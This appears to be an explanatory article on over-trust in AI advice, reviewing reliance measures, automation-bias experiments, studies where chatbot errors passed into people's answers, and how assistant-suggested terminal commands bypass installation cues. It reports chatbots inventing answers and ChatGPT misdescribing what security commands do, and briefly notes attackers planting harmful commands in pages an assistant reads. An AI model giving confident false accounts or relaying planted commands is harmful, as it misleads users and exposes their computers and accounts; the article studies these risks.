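# Over-trust in AI advice, and the use of friction and warnings to counter it

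## What over-trust is and how it is measured

An AI assistant is a language-model program that answers questions and gives instructions in conversation. Over-trust means believing an assistant is more reliable than it is. The main concern is that people will then act on its advice without checking it, even when the advice is wrong or the action is risky. For example, someone whose laptop is nearly full might ask an assistant how to free disk space and get a line of code to paste into the terminal, a program that runs text commands. The line might only empty a cache, but it could also delete a folder of photographs or download and run a stranger's program. Attackers have used this very question to spread malware. A person who needs to ask usually can't tell from the line itself what it will do, and finding out takes more time and effort than pasting it.

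Over-trust is an older problem than chatbots. Psychologists and engineers first studied it in cockpits and control rooms, and most of the terms used to describe it come from that research.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, although everyday speech often uses the words interchangeably. It defines trust as the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. In Lee and See's account, beliefs shape trust and trust shapes intention, but time, workload and effort also affect whether a person acts on that intention. Someone may trust an AI assistant but never paste its command because their employer has locked the terminal, or doubt the command and paste it anyway because a deadline is an hour away.

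Trust can be too general as well as too high. Lee and See use "specificity" to mean how closely a person's trust is tied to particular functions of a system. A user who runs the computer commands an assistant suggests because its recipes were good has trust of low specificity.

Over-reliance is following AI advice when it is wrong, under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right, and appropriate reliance is avoiding both. These are behaviours, so researchers have to observe what people do to measure them, whereas trust can be recorded with a questionnaire. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. A user may rate a system highly just because it tends to agree with them.

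### Automation bias in the cockpit

Parasuraman and Riley set out the older terms in 1997. "Use" is an operator's choice to switch automation on or off. "Misuse" is overreliance, which can lead people to monitor poorly or decide badly. "Disuse" is neglect of automation that would have helped, and they name false alarms as a common cause. (A fourth term, "abuse", covers designers and managers who automate a job without regard for the effect on the people doing it.)

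Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking and thinking for oneself, is one route to misuse. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when the laptop owner pastes a harmful command. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in.

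The best-known measurements of both errors come from the psychologist Linda Skitka, with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a desktop flight simulator. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed buttons in response to 100 events. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events, and on six others it gave a directive that the instruments contradicted.

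Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 percent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 percent). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives (about 65 percent), even though the correct information was on the same screen and they knew which source to believe.

Students with the aid still did better overall than those without it, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, because the aid was right much more often than it was wrong. The aid was 94 percent reliable both in announcing events and in giving directives, but its users estimated these figures at about 81 and 82 percent. By their own estimates they trusted the aid too little, yet they followed most of its wrong directives. The experiment therefore shows that a trust rating can be a poor guide to behaviour. It does not prove that the students'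 trust was low when they acted, because they gave their estimates after the session, and some may have lowered them because of failures they had noticed.

These were undergraduates earning course credit, but professional pilots have also over-trusted automation. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulator trials in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after seeing a false engine-fire message, even though the researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

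Skitka's second study, in which 144 students worked alone or in pairs, was in effect an early trial of warnings. Some students were told that they could check the aid's directives, some were told that they must, and some were trained about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. For half of the participants, the word "Verify" appeared with every directive. Neither the word nor having a partner made a difference. The training reduced the average number of wrong directives that students followed, out of six, from 3.84 under the ordinary instructions to 2.59, but it had no effect on missed events.

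### The usual measures

Most later experiments, including 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, use a two-step design. A participant answers a question, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. The experimenters know which advice is wrong, often because they planted it. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a research synthesis for Microsoft, lay out the possible results as a table of four cells: right or wrong advice, accepted or rejected. Two rates follow from it:

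- Overreliance is the share of wrong advice that people follow.
- Under-reliance is the share of right advice that people reject.

Someone who would have given the same answer without the AI still counts here as having followed it. To avoid this, some researchers report the switch fraction, the share of answers that people change to match the advice. Others look only at cases where the advice could have made a difference. Raees and Papangelis describe two such measures, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. One is how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice, and the other is how often people who start out right keep their answer when the advice is wrong.

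For numerical estimates there is a graded measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Weight of advice is the change in a user's estimate divided by the gap between their first estimate and the advice. If a user guesses that clearing a cache will free 10 gigabytes, the assistant's estimate is 30, and the user settles on 25, the weight of advice is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. A value of 0 means the user ignored the advice, and 1 means the user adopted it fully. The formula is undefined when the advice matches the first guess, and it does not measure the quality of the advice.

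The rate at which people follow an AI's advice doesn't show whether they follow it when it is right. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two times in three and people who follow it two times in three. They can score 100 percent if they override it exactly when it is wrong, but they score only 33.3 percent if every override falls on a right recommendation.

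Overreliance does not always reflect bad judgement. Passi and colleagues quote a case in which a person is right 60 percent of the time and the AI is right 99.999 percent of the time. If the person is unsure, they should follow the AI. On the rare occasion when the AI is wrong, the usual measure will still record a failure, because it counts bad results regardless of whether the decision to follow the AI was reasonable.

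### Why one rate is not enough

An invented example shows the problem with reporting overreliance alone. An AI answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. A user follows 63 of the 70 right answers and 24 of the 30 wrong ones. The user rejects the other 13, which means answering without the advice and sometimes reaching the same answer as the AI anyway. The user gets 40 percent of those 13 right. After the designers add a warning, the user follows 49 of the right answers and 18 of the wrong ones.

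| | No warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 70) | 63 | 49 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 30) | 24 | 18 |
| Advice rejected | 13 | 33 |
| Correct after rejecting (40%) | 5.2 | 13.2 |
| Overreliance | 80% | 60% |
| Under-reliance | 10% | 30% |
| Total score | 68.2 | 62.2 |

The warning reduces overreliance by 20 points, but the user ends up with six fewer correct answers. It leads the user to reject 20 more pieces of advice, 14 of which are right. Working alone, the user answers only 8 of those 20 questions correctly. The extra caution would increase the number of correct answers only if the user got more than 70 percent of those questions (14 out of 20) right alone.

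The user has also become no better at telling good advice from bad. Before the warning, the user followed 90 percent of right answers and 80 percent of wrong ones. Afterwards, the user followed 70 percent and 60 percent, so the gap stayed at 10 points. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) distinguish how often people follow AI advice from how well they choose when to follow it. They first calculate the best score a person could reach by choosing, case by case, between their own answer and the AI's. They then calculate the best score possible for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the real participant did. The first score minus the second is the loss from following too much or too little. The second score minus the participant's actual score is the loss from following on the wrong occasions. The invented example matches their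 method only roughly, because their rate of following covers only cases where the person and the AI disagree, and the example does not separate those out.

Their framework also shows that the usual definitions can count a user as overreliant when that user should have followed the AI more. If the user alone is right 40 percent of the time on every kind of question, the user with advice is right 68.2 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the AI alone. A user who cannot tell good advice from bad should therefore have followed the AI more, yet the standard measure puts this user's overreliance at 80 percent. Guo and colleagues point to the same contradiction in published experiments.

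The trade-off also appears in real data. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed five public studies with 1,074 participants. In the study on judging art, people who were better at resisting misleading advice tended to do worse on separate trials where the advice was correct. Some of what looks like good judgement about bad advice may therefore be a general reluctance to take any advice. Researchers do not always collect the data needed to distinguish the two. Of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 13 measured overreliance and only 8 measured under-reliance.

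A countermeasure therefore has to be judged on both kinds of error and on how much harm each one does. The invented score gives one point per question, but a harmful command can do far more damage than that. The warning keeps the user from following six pieces of wrong advice but lowers the score by six points. If following a piece of wrong advice does extra damage worth more than one point, the warning is better overall. Installing unknown software may well do that much damage, but using a wrong synonym probably won't.

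### What changes with language models

All of this assumes a question with a known answer and advice that a person either takes or leaves. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that language models do not fit this assumption in several ways. The models' answers are open-ended and often only partly right. For example, an assistant might explain correctly what a cache is but then give a command with the wrong folder in it. If a reader accepts the explanation, fixes the folder and runs the command, it is hard to say whether they followed the advice.

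People also use assistants conversationally. The laptop owner pastes a command, gets an error message, pastes the error back into the chat and receives a second command, then a third. No single moment of decision separates the person's judgement from the assistant's, and an early suggestion may shape everything after it. The same assistant also gives advice on code, illness and whether to leave a job, and for the last of these there is no known correct answer to check the advice against. This range of subjects makes it easy to carry trust over from a subject where the assistant has earned it to one where it has not.

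Ibrahim and colleagues propose several replacement measures. Researchers could compare a user's draft with the final text to see how much of the assistant's wording remains, or track how adoption changes from turn to turn. They could record whether people open the sources. Most importantly, they could measure outcomes, such as whether the user reached the goal, waiting days or weeks when consequences take time to appear. For the laptop owner, that would mean checking whether the disk has more room, whether any files are missing, and perhaps a month later whether anyone has stolen a password.

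In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 77 people take a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip with the help of a chatbot. The researchers planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers and measured overreliance by the extent to which those errors appeared in the finished work. They also logged every click, scroll and paste. People with high overreliance tended to start without reading the task carefully and to paste whole sections with little editing. Some hesitated, asked the chatbot a follow-up question, and then accepted the error anyway. The researchers told participants to use the chatbot and set time limits that made its help necessary, so the study is better evidence of what overreliance looks like than of how common it is.

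How common over-trust is outside the laboratory remains unclear. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that evidence of harm from overreliance on language models is thin and consists largely of isolated cases. They attribute this partly to a lack of suitable measures, which is plausible, but a lack of measures doesn't show that the problem is large. They also expect better models to make the remaining errors harder to spot, because the surrounding output will be more convincing. Better models also make indiscriminate warnings less useful. If an assistant is wrong once in a hundred answers, a warning that makes people reject advice at random will, on average, make them reject 99 correct answers for every wrong one.

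### Friction and warnings

Designers can intervene in two broad ways, with friction or with warnings. Friction is a step, delay or limit added on purpose so that a person thinks before acting, such as a pause before a command will run. A cognitive forcing function is friction that makes the person reason first, for example by giving an answer before seeing the AI's. A warning is text that names a danger and explains how to avoid it, such as "This command permanently deletes everything in the folder; check the folder's name before you press Enter." "AI can make mistakes" is a disclaimer, a general notice that stays the same however risky the command is. Ibrahim and colleagues list extra clicks and disclaimers together as ways to slow people down at critical points, although a disclaimer, unlike an extra click, requires no action. Both also face a problem that Parasuraman and Riley described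 for cockpit alarms. Designers often set an alarm without considering how rare the danger is, so most of its alerts are false and operators stop using it.

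## Why people follow AI advice that is wrong

The kind of friction or warning that might help depends on why people follow wrong advice. For example, a person might never consider leaving a question open, or might have doubts but find checking too tedious. Several recent experiments have tried to separate these causes, mostly by deliberately giving people wrong advice and changing the conditions under which they receive it.

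### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Most experiments on reliance count right and wrong answers. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, also counted how often people chose not to answer. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline any of them. Some participants could also ask Step 3.5 Flash, a language model. The researchers chose details they expected to be rarely described online, so the model nearly always invented an answer. After the first experiment, they showed recorded wrong answers from the model instead of querying it live.

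In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, and people with it declined 6 percent. In a repeat, the figures were 44 and 3 percent. Three more experiments tested whether money would make people more careful. Half of the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the results as shares of all questions.

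| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The AI led people to give wrong answers to questions they could have answered correctly alone, as well as to questions they would have answered with "I don't know." Among people whose pay did not depend on accuracy, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5 percent to 9.2 percent across the three experiments, a loss of about one question in six for the average person. If the AI had only replaced "I don't know" with wrong answers, the share of correct answers would have stayed the same.

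By contrast, confidence was higher with AI. In the third experiment, the only one that measured it, average confidence without payment for accuracy was 29.6 out of 100 for people who had no AI and 75.9 for people who had it. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026), a news report, presents this rise alongside the fall in declined questions from 44 to 3 percent, but the two figures come from different experiments. In the experiment that measured confidence, far fewer people declined to answer even without AI, perhaps because being asked how confident they were encouraged them to guess.

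Payment helped a little. In the third experiment it raised the number of correct answers but had no clear effect on how often people declined to answer. The researchers suspected that participants had forgotten the payment rule, which appeared only once, so in the fourth experiment they showed it beside every question. People with the AI then declined 8 percent of questions instead of 2 percent, and consulted the AI 4.53 times out of six instead of 5.27. The researchers had predicted that payment would have less effect on declining among people with the AI, but it made people with and without the AI more cautious by similar amounts, so most of the gap between the two groups remained.

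That gap can also be expressed in money using the payment rule. In the fourth experiment, paid participants with the AI got 16 percent of the questions right, declined 8 percent and got the other 76 percent wrong. This works out to an average loss of 6 cents a question, or 36 cents over the six questions. The same calculation for participants without the AI gives a loss of about 3 cents.

In the fifth experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, much as a summary appears above search results, and unpaid participants declined just 1 percent of questions. So the effect occurs even when people have not chosen to consult an AI.

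Part of the gap may reflect effort more than judgement. The researchers counted blank answers and random typing as declining, and someone who would have typed nonsense to get through an unpaid question may have copied the AI's answer when there was one. This seems unlikely to account for most of the drop from 35 percent to 1 percent, but the counts don't separate lack of effort from a considered decision to decline.

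These experiments show how wrong advice affects people, but not how often AI advice is wrong, because the researchers chose the questions and the model so that the advice would be wrong. When they tried the same questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but were frequently right on the others. Nobody has yet tested whether advice that is usually correct reduces "I don't know" answers as much.

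Not pasting a terminal command is the equivalent of answering "I don't know." A laptop owner who doesn't know how to free disk space, and has no command to paste, can't run a harmful one. An assistant that always gives a command removes this accidental protection. This is an extrapolation from film trivia, where a mistake cost at most 10 cents, and people may be more careful with their own files.

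### Letting the AI do the reasoning

The film questions tested memory, and someone who never noticed the colour of the uniform can't work it out. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used problems that people could solve for themselves. People often adopted the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead, which Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender". They contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task, such as a sum to a calculator, but keeps thinking about the whole.

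The idea extends the psychological theory that divides thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Shaw and Nave add a System 3 for reasoning that takes place outside the head, in an AI. In offloading, System 2 still directs the reasoning and uses what System 3 provides. In surrender, System 3's answer arrives before System 2 has started, and the person never deliberates.

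Their three experiments, with 1,372 people, used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents, which anyone can confirm by adding the two prices.

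Participants could open a chat with GPT-4o beside each question. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, each with a short rationale. In the first experiment, 238 people had access to the chatbot and 121 did not. Those with access opened it for a little over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7 percent of its correct answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones.

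| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, its answer correct | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, its answer wrong | 31.5% |

The 79.8 percent figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence, because the planted error was the mistake people tend to make anyway. People working alone got more than half of the questions wrong, so some of those who "followed" the chatbot would have reached the same answer without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a safer measure, although it includes questions for which people never opened the chat. The effect on regular users is larger. In the second experiment, people with no time limit who opened the chat at least twice scored 80.0 percent when its answer was correct and 20.4 percent when it was wrong.

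The count of surrender has the same problem, because a final answer is weak evidence of what someone was thinking. Across the three experiments, Shaw and Nave classify 73.2 percent of the cases in which someone consulted a chatbot that was wrong as surrender, because the person gave the chatbot's answer. They classify another 19.7 percent as offloading, because the person overrode the chatbot and got the question right. In the remaining cases, the person rejected the chatbot's answer but gave a different wrong one. Someone who worked through the problem, made the usual mistake and then saw the chatbot agree would count as having surrendered. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that an AI's errors pass into people's answers, but weaker evidence that those people had stopped thinking.

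As with the film questions, access to the AI raised people's confidence, from 65.3 to 77.0 out of 100 in the first experiment, even though about half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers did not report significantly less confidence.

In the third experiment, half of the 450 people had a reason to check the advice. They earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and they learned after each question whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3 percent of the wrong advice they consulted, compared with 20.0 percent in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed slightly more of the correct advice, 92.2 percent compared with 87.6 percent.

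This is better than a general rise in caution, which would have led people to reject more correct advice too. The gap between how often people followed correct and wrong advice grew from about 8 percentage points to about 35. Many of them could therefore tell good advice from bad when they had a reason to try, but they still followed more than half of the wrong answers.

This experiment combined payment and feedback, so it isn't clear which caused the effect. If it was mainly the feedback, the result may not apply well to software. A person who pastes a command that steals passwords may see the disk space information they wanted and get no sign for weeks that anything is wrong.

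### The effort of checking

Payment matters partly because checking an AI's answers takes effort. Before chatbots became the usual subject of these experiments, studies repeatedly found that people did not catch more of an AI's mistakes when it explained its answers, though researchers had expected them to. Some researchers attributed this to cognitive biases, which would make overreliance very hard to avoid.

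Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people decide whether to engage with an AI's explanation by weighing the effort against the benefits. They can do the task alone, use the explanation to check the AI's answer, or simply accept the answer, which takes almost no effort. If studying the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, it gives people no new reason to check the answer, so they keep accepting it.

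A simple version of the trade-off, for one piece of advice, is:

value of checking = chance the advice is wrong × chance the check catches it × harm avoided

A check is worthwhile when the average harm it prevents outweighs the time it takes. Suppose that one command in 100 is harmful, that a careful check catches half of the harmful ones, and that the harm costs $200 to fix. A check is then worth $1 on average. Few people would spend 20 minutes on it, though many would spend ten seconds. If the harm is instead a $10,000 theft from a bank account, the same check is worth $50, and spending 20 minutes on it seems reasonable.

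These numbers are invented, and few people would do the sum consciously, but the example shows how over-trust affects the decision to check. Someone who believes that only one command in 1,000 is harmful will value the check at a tenth of what it is worth. Someone who thinks the worst outcome is an error message will also undervalue the check, even if they correctly estimate how often the assistant is wrong.

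Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The researchers varied the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake, and all three affected overreliance. Explanations reduced overreliance only when they made checking the AI's answer easier than solving the maze, as they did on hard mazes. In the last study, the researchers adapted a method from research on mental effort to estimate how much people valued different explanations.

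A maze is a favourable case for this account because someone who sees a proposed route can trace it and find out whether it gets through. An assistant's explanation of a terminal command is often much harder to check, because the reader must already know the commands to judge whether the description matches them. A sentence such as "this clears temporary files" is easy to read but doesn't make the command any easier to check.

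Later work with language models supports the part of the account about benefits. In both the film experiments and the reasoning experiments, people relied less on wrong advice when they were paid for accuracy, although Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback. The prospects for explanations look worse than they did in 2023. Liu and colleagues point out that language models quickly produce large amounts of new text, which makes checking harder and leads readers to mistake fluency and length for accuracy. They also cite research in which explanations backfired. The chatbot in the reasoning experiments gave a rationale with every answer, and people still followed about four in five of the wrong ones. Because no version left out the rationale, those experiments can't show whether it made people more or less likely to follow wrong answers.

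Time pressure did not increase reliance on the AI in Shaw and Nave's second experiment, although this account implies that it should, because checking is harder when time is short. They gave 228 people 30 seconds per question and let 257 others take as long as they liked. The hurried group opened the chat slightly less often, for 49.9 percent of questions compared with 53.9 percent, and followed its wrong answers at about the same rate, 72.3 percent compared with 74.6 percent. One possible reason is that asking a chatbot and reading its reply also use up the 30 seconds.

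The time limit did make people worse at recovering from a bad answer. Under time pressure, people who consulted a chatbot that was wrong rejected its answer and got the question right only 6.2 percent of the time, about 12 percentage points less often than without the limit. More of them rejected the chatbot's answer but gave another wrong one. A person in a hurry may therefore notice that the chatbot's answer seems wrong but lack the time to find the right one.

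Countermeasures that make people reason first help only if those people can reach a better answer by thinking for longer. Many people can solve the bat-and-ball problem with another half-minute, but a laptop owner who can't read terminal commands gains little from more time to look at one.

### Disliking AI is little protection

People who dislike AI are not necessarily safer from its mistakes. Many people do dislike it. A 2026 survey of 2,000 members of the public, described in King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds*, found that 48 percent would rather avoid AI and 41 percent are afraid of it.

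Researchers at City St George's, University of London, found that an aversion to AI does not reduce its influence on people's decisions, as pressetext's *KI-Skeptiker nicht vor deren Einfluss geschützt* reported in November 2026.

Musso and Kappes (2023) asked 138 people in one experiment and 578 in another whether they preferred advice from a human or an AI. The participants then received advice from one or the other while playing an investment game with money at stake, over 32 rounds in the first experiment and 26 in the second. According to the abstract, *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, participants used AI and human advice to a similar degree even if they preferred human advice, though strong preferences were related to how well they integrated the information.

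These results may seem to conflict with those of Shaw and Nave, who found that attitudes mattered a great deal. In their first experiment, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a questionnaire about trust in AI had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer once they had consulted the chatbot. But the two questions differ. Trust is largely a belief about how reliable the AI is, whereas a preference for human advice can rest on something else, such as enjoying human contact or worrying about jobs. A person can resent a chatbot and still assume that its figures are right. (Shaw and Nave gave their trust questionnaire after the task, so experience with the chatbot may also have affected the scores.)

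Dislike of AI advice may be even weaker when the topic is software. In the first study of *Me vs. the machine*, 283 people rated their preference on ten topics from 0 for AI advice to 100 for human advice. The average was 62.87, so people preferred human advice overall, most strongly on dating and relationships. "Technology and software" was the only topic on which they leaned towards AI, with an average of 46.08.

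### Is it rational to follow the advice?

All these results can be read more charitably. Following an adviser that is usually right is sensible, even if it occasionally leads to a mistake. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a system with a better record can be the best choice. Marcoccia and colleagues also consider it usually rational to follow AI advice, and they deliberately made the advice in their study wrong to rule out sensible delegation to a reliable tool as an explanation for their results.

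Their design doesn't fully rule out that explanation. The AI was unreliable on these questions, but the participants had no particular reason to expect this. Under the payment rule, answering pays off on average whenever the chance of being right is above 50 percent. Paid participants with the AI reported an average confidence of 73.5 out of 100. If that number reflects what they believed, answering was the right decision by their own estimate, and their mistake was to overestimate their chance of being right. Participants without the AI had an average confidence of 37.7 yet declined only 21 percent of the questions, which suggests that they were the ones who answered too readily. The near-disappearance of "I don't know" is therefore roughly what one would expect from reasonable people who overestimated the AI.

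On the reasoning problems, too, it is hard to call people's reliance on the chatbot foolish as a general policy. The chatbot was right about half of the time, so someone who copied every answer without reading the question would have scored about 50 percent. People who had the chatbot averaged about 51 percent across questions with correct and wrong advice, slightly better than the 45.8 percent scored by people working alone.

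The City St George's finding about dislike is also consistent with this explanation. Preferring to deal with a person is not evidence that the AI's advice is wrong, so a rational investor would set that preference aside when deciding how much weight to give the advice.

In the film experiments, people who were paid for accuracy consulted the AI less than those who weren't, and got more answers right. Some of the unpaid people must therefore have had knowledge that they didn't bother to use. This counts against the idea that people followed the AI simply because they thought it more accurate than themselves, since payment should then have made them consult it at least as often. It is compatible with the cost-benefit account, in which people also follow the AI to save effort. A person with nothing to gain from a right answer may quite rationally put in no effort, but the habit may persist when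 there is something to lose.

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people who received payment and feedback got 64.2 percent right on the question they answered without the chatbot and 63.3 percent on the questions where they had it. On average, the chatbot no longer helped them, yet they still followed most of the wrong answers they consulted. However, seven questions gave them little chance to learn how unreliable it was, and they may have opened the chat mainly for the questions they found hardest.

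People can follow wrong AI advice even when they have an explicit reason to discount it. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two fictional index funds, one of which was strictly better than the other. The study had 3,700 participants, according to the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026). A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose that fund by more than 20 percentage points, and a chatbot that promoted the worse fund lowered the same share by almost 30 points.

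The chatbot's fund recommendations influenced people just as strongly when the researchers presented it as belonging to a bank and disclosed that the bank had an interest in the outcome. A person who can't compare funds might reasonably accept a chatbot's recommendation, but anyone judging an adviser by its reliability should have given this advice less weight. Human advisers whom the researchers paid to promote a fund also swayed people, but significantly less than the chatbot did.

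People usually resist advice more than the participants in the film and fund experiments did. Research on advice from other people, cited by Marcoccia and colleagues, finds that people typically move only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards the adviser's, a weight of advice of about 0.33. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* likewise describes people as giving some weight to an adviser's reliability and past accuracy, but often making too little use of good advice. The film and fund experiments didn't measure weight of advice, so an exact comparison isn't possible.

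Following AI advice can be rational on average, but that reasoning holds only when the current question resembles those the AI has answered accurately. An assistant's good recipes are weak evidence that its installation command is correct, and one wrong command can do more harm than all the earlier answers did good. If an attacker planted the command in a web page the assistant read, the assistant's past accuracy is hardly evidence, because the attacker chose the command to be harmful.

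## How an assistant makes installing software look routine

An attacker who gets a harmful command to someone still needs that person to run it. Installing software used to give people several chances to stop and think. Most of those chances disappear when the instructions come from an assistant, or seem to, whether the command is harmless, mistaken or malicious.

### What an installed program can do

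On a personal computer, a program usually has the same rights as the person who started it. It can read that person's files, send copies over the internet and set itself to start whenever the computer does. The operating system blocks access to a few things, such as the camera, until the user agrees. If the user enters an administrator password, the program can also change the operating system.

Some software comes as packages, bundles of ready-made code that programmers rely on and can download from a public registry with one command. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, note that installing a Python or JavaScript package can let an attacker run any code on the user's computer.

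A laptop owner who pastes a command that downloads and runs a program takes the same risk as someone who opens an app from a stranger, but is unlikely to think of it as installing software.

### The cues that used to slow people down

Someone installing a program from the web typically visits an unfamiliar site, then opens a file in the downloads folder, then perhaps sees an alert from the operating system and a request for a password. None of these proves that the program is dangerous, and people often click past them, but at each one a person may wonder whether to continue.

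People use surface cues to judge software, though not always well. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I'm regretting that I hit run*, gave 36 people a standard Windows laptop and prompted them to install six real programs, three of them malicious. iHLS, a security news site, reports that participants judged 75 percent of the programs correctly before they had extra help. TechRadar's *Good news* reports that they caught 88 percent of the malware. If both figures describe the same session, they were right about only 62 percent of the harmless programs. They leaned towards suspicion, perhaps because they were in a laboratory. Less experienced participants rejected legitimate programs over spelling errors or clunky design, yet sometimes missed subtler signs of real malware.

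An assistant's answer rarely has spelling errors or a clunky design. It also changes each of the older cues:

| Cue | Program from a website | Command from an assistant's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar site | The user sees a stranger's web address | The user sees the assistant's own site |
| Download | A file appears in the downloads folder | The command fetches the file out of sight |
| System alert | The operating system may check the app and object | Often no alert appears |
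| Password request | It interrupts the installation | It looks like one more step in the job |

The alert often fails to appear because of how macOS decides what to check. When a web browser saves a file, macOS attaches a quarantine mark to it. The mark tells Gatekeeper, the part of macOS that checks downloaded apps, to examine the app when the user first opens it. A file that a terminal command fetches may never get the mark. Gatekeeper also doesn't inspect pasted lines of text, according to Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust*, a security company's account of an attack in December 2025. (Apple has since added an alert for some pastes into the terminal.)

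Honest developers also tell people to install many coding tools by pasting one line, so the absence of a download or an alert is not suspicious in itself.

The layout of the answer may make people even less cautious. The risky line might be step three of five, written in the same typeface and calm tone as routine steps like opening the terminal and restarting the computer. A person who has just pasted two lines that worked has some reason to expect the third to work too. The evidence comes from incidents, not from experiments that varied the layout, so it is unclear how much any of this matters by itself.

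### Why assistants suggest the terminal so often

Assistants also show terminal commands to people who would otherwise seldom see them. To check a Mac's disk for errors, most human advisers would recommend Disk Utility, a built-in app with buttons, but an assistant is more likely to give a command. In The Eclectic Light Company's *Why does AI tell you to use Terminal so much?* (March 2026), Howard Oakley, who writes software and advice for Mac users, attributes this to language models working with text. A command is already text, whereas a series of clicks is hard to describe, and people increasingly demonstrate it on video instead.

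Oakley did not test this explanation, but a detail from another study fits it. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, built two chatbots to guide people through Windows settings. In a pilot test, both chatbots gave the wrong locations for buttons, and the researchers had to add correct directions to the training data.

Users can tell that directions to a button are wrong when the button isn't there. Participants in that study trusted the chatbot less when they could see that its directions didn't match the screen. A wrong command can be harder to notice, because a command often runs and prints something whether or not it does what the assistant described.

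Oakley tested five procedures that ChatGPT offered for finding out whether a Mac had ever detected malware and whether its defences were up to date. All five were terminal commands, although two of the tasks were easy to do without the terminal. None did what ChatGPT claimed:

- ChatGPT described the first as a search of Apple's "internal security logs", which don't exist. The command searched the Mac's general log and returned 1,505 entries, too many and too varied to be useful. It was meant to cover 30 days, but the full records went back about four.
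- The second and third searched the same log for malware that macOS had removed or blocked in the past year. ChatGPT added that if the second printed nothing, macOS had removed no malware in that time.
- The fourth was meant to confirm that the Mac's malware definitions were current. On one of Oakley's Macs it produced 6,528 lines that repeated the same two names, with no dates or version numbers.
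- The fifth listed the Mac's malware-scanning modules as a way to verify that its security was intact. A user can see the same list by opening a folder, and it doesn't verify that.

The second command is probably the most misleading. The log keeps only a few days of full records, so an empty result is almost no evidence of what happened over the past year, but a worried user would take it to mean that nothing is wrong.

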